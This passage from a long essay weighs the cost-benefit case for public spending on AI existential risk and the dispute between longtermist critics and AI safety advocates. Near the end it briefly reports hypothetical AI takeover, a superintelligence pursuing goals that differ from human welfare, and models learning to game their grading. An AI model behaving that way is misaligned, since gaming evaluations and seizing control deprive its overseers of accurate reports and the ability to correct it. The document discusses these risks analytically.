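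One commenter estimated that a campaign to pause AI development might cost a few billion dollars for each year of delay. An extra year for everyone on Earth is 8 billion years of life, so the cost would be around $1 per year of healthy life, far less than for bednets. But this assumes that everyone would otherwise die a year sooner and that the campaign would succeed. If a $4 billion campaign had a 1% chance of securing a one-year pause, and there was a 10% chance that everyone would otherwise die a year sooner, the cost would be $500 per year of life, about eight times the figure for bednets in the simplified population.

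Another reader wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name and keep its general careers service. Even if catastrophe was five years away, she wrote, the world would need people to reduce human and animal suffering in the time left. The staff member who replied agreed that such work was incredibly valuable, but said 80,000 Hours thought its own next efforts would do the most good on AI.

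## 2021 to 2025: what cost-benefit analysis says governments should spend

In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued each death that a safety measure was expected to prevent at $11.8 million, more than 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. A government that applied its usual figure to AI could therefore justify projects that a donor would find far too expensive compared with bednets. Several writers have argued on these grounds that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore future generations.

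### The value of a statistical life

The $11.8 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death.

Economists estimate these amounts by surveying people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers accept for the danger of servicing nuclear reactors, or how much shoppers spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The estimates are rough. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

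To judge a proposed rule, a US agency multiplies the dollar value it places on preventing one death by the number of deaths the rule should prevent, then compares the result with the rule's cost. Later benefits count for less. The White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to try discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, and at 7% a death prevented ten years from now counts about half as much as one prevented now. Presidents since Reagan have required this analysis for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules because agencies took too little account of the results.

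Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, applied the same reasoning to threats to human survival in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid them, and later economists cite him as a precedent.

The argument reached many effective altruists in October 2021 through an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. Shulman used a value of $4 million per life, which makes the death of every American a loss of $1,300 trillion. If the chance of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord estimated for existential catastrophe, removing a hundredth of that risk is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone. Shulman thought that intelligent spending could do it for much less. The calculation is rough because it doesn't discount a danger spread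 over a hundred years, but it doesn't depend on people who are not yet born.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley then worked out a fuller version, which they first posted on the EA Forum in March 2023. They have since updated the figures. They consider global catastrophes from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

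They take most of their risk estimates from Ord. Combining his 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% risk over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a decade of spending on measures that the US government could take:

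| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

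The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They think this would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They have no measurement to support that number. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The rest is multiplication:

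1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
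5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, whose share is about $517 billion.

The programme costs $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if people born after 2025 are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose conservative inputs. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than 5 times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. These figures don't count foreigners' lives or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

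### What the AI money has to achieve

AI accounts for about 3% of the listed spending, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. The package as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending would fail on its own. The pandemic measures are also backed by evidence that the AI measures lack. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. Pandemics as bad as Covid have come about once a century, but there is no such record for AI disasters.

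The AI part can, however, be tested separately. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.00155 percentage points, or one in 65,000. If only Americans now alive count, the required cut rises to about 0.0019 percentage points.

Ord's 10% per century is roughly 1% per decade if the risk is constant, so the $10 billion would have to remove about one part in 680 of the decade's AI risk. If the true risk is a tenth as large, it would have to remove one part in 68. That is a small reduction to expect from a research programme with any real prospect of working. The programme would also be large by the standards of the time. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what they proposed for the United States alone.

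Smaller countries need a larger cut in risk to justify the same spending, since they have fewer citizens to protect. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at around £2 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, a British government spending the same $10 billion would need to cut the risk by about 0.02 points, some thirteen times as much as the American government would. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures that none of them would fund alone. This would make more projects worthwhile, but the countries would have to reach an agreement, and each has some incentive to let the others pay.

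### Why they think the longtermist argument overshoots

Longtermists also want governments to spend more on these dangers, but Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument would justify too much. It says that the loss would be overwhelming if future generations never existed, which implies that people alive today should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

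On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 expected future lives. At $7 million per life, without discounting, a government should be willing to pay $700 billion for that reduction. If only the 8 billion people now alive are counted, the same reduction saves eight expected lives and is worth $56 million. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to combine a longtermist count of lives with a government's price per life when they ask for money. They cite Jason Matheny's 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, as an example of combining the two.

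Shulman and Thornley also describe what a government might do if it took the argument seriously. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going. Most citizens care somewhat about whether future generations exist, but not nearly enough to vote for it. Shulman and Thornley also think it would be morally objectionable to impose the policy against voters' wishes.

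This objection applies to a demanding form of longtermism that, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, many longtermists don't hold. Ord suggested in *The Precipice* that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on existential risk, which would still leave money for public goods such as parks. A government could give future people some weight and still limit what it asks of people alive today. But an official needs cost-benefit analysis, not just a commitment to give future people "some weight", to work out how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending.

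Shulman and Thornley also claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting the ordinary test, because the measures longtermists most want, including AI safety, already pass it. Extra measures would add less than they seem to, because each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first probability, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

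This is plausible if the list of affordable measures includes the best ones. It is less convincing for AI if the most effective measure is one that requires large sacrifices, such as a long delay in developing the technology. Shulman and Thornley say that a strong longtermist government would regulate new technology very cautiously, which might cause people to miss out on cures for diseases.

### Refuges and other goods for the future

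Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but appeal strongly to longtermists. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, though it would save very few of the people now alive.

Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for others. There is precedent for counting such concern. When the US Justice Department analysed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

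They therefore leave longtermists the role of persuading people to care more. A 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber gives some reason to think longtermists could. In one version, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, respondents did not have to pay for anything, and someone who judges extinction uniquely bad may still not want to pay a tax to prevent it.

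Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to lobby, even in private, for more than the public is willing to pay for. Otherwise, they argue, other citizens may suspect that longtermists want to use the government to burden people alive today, and may shut longtermists out of politics altogether.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular programme is worth its cost, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend in total on AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He doesn't claim that 4% was the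 right amount for Covid.

Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which he takes to be $10 million. A person who values her life at that rate should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so $100,000 is more than a year's output per person. If the danger comes in the next 20 years, the country could spend around 5% of GDP a year to remove it. The spending may not remove the danger, though, so Jones built a model in which the best amount also depends on how well the spending works.

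A country should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than the dollar of consumption it replaces. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, Jones writes the condition as:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01 and the risk about 1%. Multiplying 180 by these two guesses gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP. In slides from July 2025, Jones had reached the same 1.8% with an effectiveness ten times higher (0.1) and a risk ten times lower (0.1%).

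In the full model's baseline case, half of a 1% risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest. Spending that much, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This assumption is very pessimistic. At that rate, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $12 trillion, thirty times what Shulman and Thornley allow for the same cut. Even so, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

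Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
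| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. The zero results came mostly from runs in which the risk was very low and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if the spending is assumed to be five times less effective, or if the assumed risk is lowered to 0.1%.

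These estimates give future generations no weight. When Jones adds one future generation the same size as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average person today, average optimal spending rises to 18.4% of GDP and the share of runs in which it is zero falls to 15%. If Jones instead leaves out future people but allows the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rises slightly more, to 20.7%.

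### A problem with the model's units

These percentages are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The mistake seems to be in the units. With a ten-year horizon, the model measures income and spending in ten-year blocks. The remaining life of an average person a decade from now is worth about 135 years of consumption, but the equation treats it as 135 ten-year blocks, which values life at ten times what it should. With consistent units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

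The equation multiplies the risk by the value of life, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. Each of the ten-year results is therefore correct for a risk ten times as large as the one Jones gives.

| Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk in Jones's paper | Risk with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

Someone who thinks the danger is great can therefore still defend a large budget. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The questions weren't about the next ten years, so using those answers in the table assumes that most of the danger will come soon. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages must also be too high, and the best amount to spend would be zero in more than a third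 of them.

The simpler argument about paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk does not depend on the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify. With 340 million Americans and $10 million per life, that money would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points to be worth spending. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would cut the risk by only about 0.001 points. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of a 0.1% risk, the first few billion dollars would achieve the needed cut. The case for spending $100 billion therefore depends on which of these guesses is closer to the truth.

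In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. He said he could not give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Guessed risks and unknown effectiveness

Economists who discussed the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research questioned most of its inputs. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called it admirably bold and said that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data. But in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he pointed out that Covid was clearly killing people and everyone could see what the response cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would pay for. The United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on climate change,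 where the trends are easier to predict and the disasters more concrete.

Lashkari also doubted the surveys, because people's answers about small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. He quoted critics who thought the questions in the best-known survey of AI researchers reflected the point of view of people already worried about extinction. He suggested that a government that can't settle on a single probability might prepare for the worst case within a range. That could lead it to spend more than Jones recommends, so uncertainty about the risk is not in itself a reason to do less.

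Lashkari's most serious objection is that Jones treats safety as something a country buys separately while AI develops as it otherwise would. Lashkari observed that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety requires slowing AI down, the cost includes whatever people would have gained from faster progress, and a model with a separate safety budget leaves that out.

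The economist Joshua Gans went further after attending the conference. In *i think we will be ok*, he wrote that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligence is to dramatically slow AI progress, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. His first claim is too strong. Companies and governments already pay for research on controlling AI systems, though nobody has shown how much that research lowers the risk of extinction.

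In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), the economist Judith Chevalier compares the recommendation with what countries do about asteroids. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the chance of a deadly impact over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Polls show that the public likes asteroid defence, so public indifference doesn't explain the low figure.

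Chevalier considers several explanations. People may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. They may also not regard extinction as equal to the sum of everyone's deaths, which the standard method assumes. Countries may be relying on each other to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects even those that paid nothing. She expects this problem to be worse with AI, because a country that keeps developing it quickly may gain a great deal while others pay for safety. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they should do, since underspending on asteroids is a poor reason to underspend on AI safety.

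### Why a donor needs a different test

A government compares AI safety with other ways of protecting its own citizens, while a donor can compare it with bednets, which save a life for about $4,500. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme cut the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is excellent value by government standards but still more than three times what the best health charities spend to save a life.

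The AI work might be much more cost-effective than the programme as a whole, but it could pass the government's test without being so. $10 billion of AI work would just pass if it cut the risk by 0.00155 percentage points, which would save about 77,000 people worldwide at roughly $130,000 each. To save as many people as the charities could with the same money, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.044 percentage points, nearly thirty times as much.

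## 2021 to 2026: critics of longtermism and supporters of AI safety from outside it

In July 2021 the magazine Current Affairs published an attack on longtermism by Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had worked inside the movement for years. Torres argued that longtermism was dangerous and that the fixation on superintelligent AI was one of its products. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others extended the criticism to AI safety as a field. They argue that AI safety is largely longtermism put into practice, so people who reject the philosophy should distrust the work. Over the same years, a growing number of people warned about AI without mentioning the far future.

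### The charge

*The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) begins with a remark by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it became a runaway process. Torres traces this attitude to Bostrom, arguing that if what matters most is that humanity eventually fills the universe with happy minds, a disaster from which civilisation recovers is a small setback, however many people it kills.

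Torres asks readers to imagine two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other adds a millionth of a percentage point to the chance that 10^14 people will exist in the future. On Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic the buttons are equally good, so a longtermist would have to flip a coin. Torres finds this appalling and worries about what a political leader who believed it might feel entitled to do. Torres also quotes Bostrom's "priority number one" line without his qualification that it applies to standard utilitarians.

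Torres wants people to care about the long term without becoming longtermists. Torres does not think future people matter less than present ones, but objects to the idea that humanity has a duty to create as many happy beings as possible. In a second essay that year, for the magazine Aeon, Torres added that longtermists cannot simply recommend leaving dangerous technologies unbuilt, because their definition of existential catastrophe includes humanity never developing advanced technology.

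Gebru came to the subject from research on algorithmic bias. She had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In November 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed, she wrote in Wired that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety. Her main complaint was that wealthy donors who feared a hypothetical AI apocalypse were funding research and companies that built ever larger models, while those models were already harming people.

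At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she described how she first heard the argument. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance who had just been to an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel spoke told her that AI was the most important thing to work on. The acquaintance's reason was that so many people would live in the future that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligence destroying humanity outweighed everything else. She thought this was ridiculous, and at the time she could ignore the people who believed it, but later they were funding the biggest companies in her field.

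In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, connects the rest. Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle back to eugenics because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, they also point to shared members and billionaire backers, discriminatory attitudes, and a common belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres argue that this belief drives the race to build AGI, and that companies call themselves safety organisations to avoid answering for the harm they do.

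Gleiberman goes further in *Effective Altruism* and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that its leaders turned transhumanist optimism into talk of safety and existential risk to make the underlying project look humanitarian.

### Founders and funders

Much of the history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote the early arguments, and both had been transhumanists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a paper on ways to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, also starts with those two and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence.

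The claims about money are also well supported. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that this is about 60% of the field's external funding. Some of the money went to companies building AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year.

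Those payments raise a serious objection. If people who feared AI helped to start the companies now racing to build it, they may have made the danger worse. Yudkowsky has made similar complaints for years. The objection is to particular grants and investments, not to anyone's philosophy, and people who think the danger is real have more reason to raise it than people who don't.

Two early warnings about AI came from people who were not longtermists and had no connection with the movements in the acronym. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine that acts too fast for its operators to interrupt had better have the purpose they really want. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) also traces the field's roots to mid-century problems in control theory.

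At the Truthdig event, Torres said that there were longtermists before the word existed, and that the word basically referred to people working to reduce existential risk. If everyone who works on existential risk is a longtermist, AI safety is longtermist by definition, and we learn nothing about what those people believe from calling them longtermists. MacAskill chose the word partly to distinguish longtermists from people who work on existential risk. Gebru and Torres do accept that not everyone trying to build AGI subscribes to the ideologies they describe.

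### From the founders to the conclusion

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". He also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to test whether an algorithm treats Black patients worse than white ones. Galton's views about race don't invalidate their findings, because the findings can be checked without relying on him.

A claim's origin matters more when people have to take it on trust. Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk came from people close to the movement. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, and Cotra and Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy. A reader who suspects that this circle selects for people who find doom plausible can reasonably give their numbers less weight. That reader can also look for estimates from other people, such as the machine learning researchers whose median answers Jones cites, and examine the arguments directly.

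The founders' ethics would also matter if it were one of the premises. It is a premise of the strong longtermist case, and Torres's buttons are a fair test of that case. But the present-lives argument leads to a different choice of button. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 expected lives. Someone who reasons this way would press the button that saves a million people, and can still think that a 5% chance of everyone's death justifies spending a great deal of money to reduce it.

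Torres's own writing shows that a person can reject longtermism and still worry about the risks of AI. In 2022, a year after the essays, they wrote an article for the Washington Post about how a superintelligence might accidentally wipe out humanity. In the passage that Futurism quoted, a machine told to establish world peace launches every nuclear weapon, because there can be no war without people. Torres wrote that programmers could forbid that plan but would not know what the machine's next plan was. This is close to Bostrom's argument about perverse instantiation, although Torres rejected Bostrom's ethics.

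Replies to Gebru and Torres have focused on their bundling of different ideologies. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Bristow and colleagues report that people inside and outside the field similarly think it worthwhile to prevent an AI catastrophe, whatever else the originators of the idea believed. Bristow and colleagues think one of the root disagreements between AI safety and its critics in AI ethics is about probability. Most people in AI safety expect that someone will eventually be able to build machines nobody can control, while most of these critics think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. That view gives a critic good reason to reject the field's priorities without appealing to the history of eugenics.

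Gebru and Torres also make the engineering argument that nobody can properly test an "everything machine", because nobody can specify what it should and should not do. People can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for, so Gebru and Torres argue that companies should build systems with well-defined uses instead. Many AI safety researchers would accept this as a case against building AGI, but it does not show that research on making AGI safer is worthless if companies build it anyway.

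### Whose harm counts

A more careful form of the origins argument is that a field's founders shape which problems its researchers notice. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure this by using language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

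Part of that gap comes from the method. The models had to assign each paper to a single category, and the instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial bias would nearly always count as ethics. The method less easily explains Silva and Oduro's finding that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. They also find that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

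These findings support the claim that "safety" has come to mean a narrow set of dangers. They are weak evidence that longtermism is the cause, since a researcher who fears that AI will kill her own children would choose the same problems. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that extinction was not in the very distant future, and that the other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. He did not appeal to unborn generations. His answer is still a poor reason to neglect surveillance, because people whom the police misidentify are harmed now, even if a catastrophe is possible in ten years.

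### AlgorithmWatch on multiplying by the future

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch criticise longtermists' method of reasoning and do not discuss eugenics. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. But they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives, because the product outweighs anything that affects only the present, including violations of human rights. They conclude that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up this method.

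This is a good description of strong longtermism, and Shulman and Thornley object to the same feature. But one can conclude that AI risk is serious without the multiplication. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. A danger on that scale competes with other urgent problems without automatically overriding them, as AlgorithmWatch wants.

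Two of their other objections do apply to the present-lives argument. They point out that a probability of AI catastrophe is a personal judgment, unlike the observed frequency of heads in a long run of coin flips, and that putting it in a formula makes it look more solid than it is. They also argue that basic rights cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. That objection applies to anyone who adds up expected deaths, whether or not the people are already alive.

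Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations might erode democracy, and countries without working democracies might then fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. If they are right, a consistent longtermist should fund some of AlgorithmWatch's work.

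### When the long term is ten years away

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to abandon the terms "near-term" and "long-term" risks, which critics often use to describe the dispute between the two fields. He recalls that forecasts such as Cotra's were still measured in decades in 2020, but many were down to single-digit years by 2024. He thinks calling something "long-term" only confuses people when leading experts expect it within the decade.

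"Near-term" is also a misleading label for bias and inequality. Bristow and colleagues note that these problems will be around for the foreseeable future, and the label can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. A biased lending system could still be rejecting applicants in 2050, long after some researchers expect humans to lose control of AI.

Häggström is a useful witness because Torres had cited him in 2021. He had warned that a political leader who took Bostrom's arithmetic to heart might commit atrocities for the sake of the far future. He nevertheless supports AI safety work, and his case for it has three premises:

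1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
2. People could do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they take great care over its goals, the machine may end up with different ones and put them ahead of human welfare.

Nothing in this list concerns people not yet born. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise, and Häggström complains that critics in AI ethics seldom try. He cites Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". He agrees that the money should go elsewhere if she is right.

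Häggström also looked for evidence that attention to AI safety takes attention away from AI ethics. One study he cites found that interest in AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after two widely reported open letters about extreme risks. In an experiment, people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on present harms. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the evidence inconclusive, but it suggests that public concern about one field does not necessarily reduce concern about the other.

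### The statements of 2023 and 2025

One of those letters was the 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, which Noema printed in full. Its signers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement doesn't mention future generations, and governments already treat pandemics and nuclear war as threats to their living citizens. It is also compatible with longtermism, so people could agree with it whether they feared for 10^24 future minds or for their own grandchildren.

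Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that leading figures in AI who use the word "extinction" are not really worried about actual humans. According to Torres, some transhumanists would be content for our species to disappear if superior digital beings replaced it, and fear only extinction without successors. This may be true of some signers, but it does not fit Hinton, whom Häggström quotes as fearing that digital intelligence will "replace us as the apex intelligence". Hinton considers that a more serious threat than discrimination, but he added that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention. Silva and Oduro leave out that clause when they quote him.

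In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble raises concerns about people becoming economically obsolete and losing freedom, dignity and control, about threats to national security, and about possible human extinction. It contains no argument about how many people might live in the future.

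Tallinn co-founded the institute and Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, so a critic can still trace this statement to the funders Torres named. But the signers included Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI. They are unlikely to share any moral theory, including the total view.

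The demand also bears on two complaints that Loi and colleagues had made for AlgorithmWatch a month earlier. They wrote that talk of superintelligence presents it as inevitable, and that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it does not threaten their profits. The signers treated superintelligence as something governments could forbid, and a ban would cost those companies a great deal.

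### Yudkowsky's reasons since 2015

Yudkowsky's public case has increasingly focused on people now alive. In June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could perform the task needed to make the world safe. Someone who counted only present lives should also accept those odds, callous as that sounds, if the alternative is that all 8 billion people die.

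The following year he wrote in Time that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He stressed that this included children who had done nothing wrong. He described a parent watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that the girl would not get to grow up.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, follows the same approach. They argue that engineers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system ends up wanting. They say its wants will probably be strange, and that people will die because a superintelligence will have other uses for the world's resources. They ask for an international agreement to stop the research. Their argument would still hold if humanity were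 going to have no descendants anyway.

He still cares about the far future, though. In 2023 somebody asked him on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population with a food supply, because then there would still be a chance of reaching the stars someday. He later deleted the post, which Torres has often quoted.

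Concern for present lives cannot support that answer, even given his pessimism. Torres reports that he puts the probability of annihilation above 95%. At 95%, doing nothing leaves 400 million expected survivors, far more than a breeding population. Someone who cared only about the living would therefore risk AGI rather than accept a war that left a few hundred thousand people. Only a person who also valued humanity's future would choose the war. The two kinds of reason support the same research, but they can lead to different conclusions about what it is permissible to sacrifice.

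### A forecast and a lawsuit in November 2026

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Developers reward models for high scores, and he worries that the models are learning to game the grading instead of learning to help people. A takeover that soon would fall within the expected lifetimes of almost everyone now alive, so the warning is alarming even without a longtermist premise.

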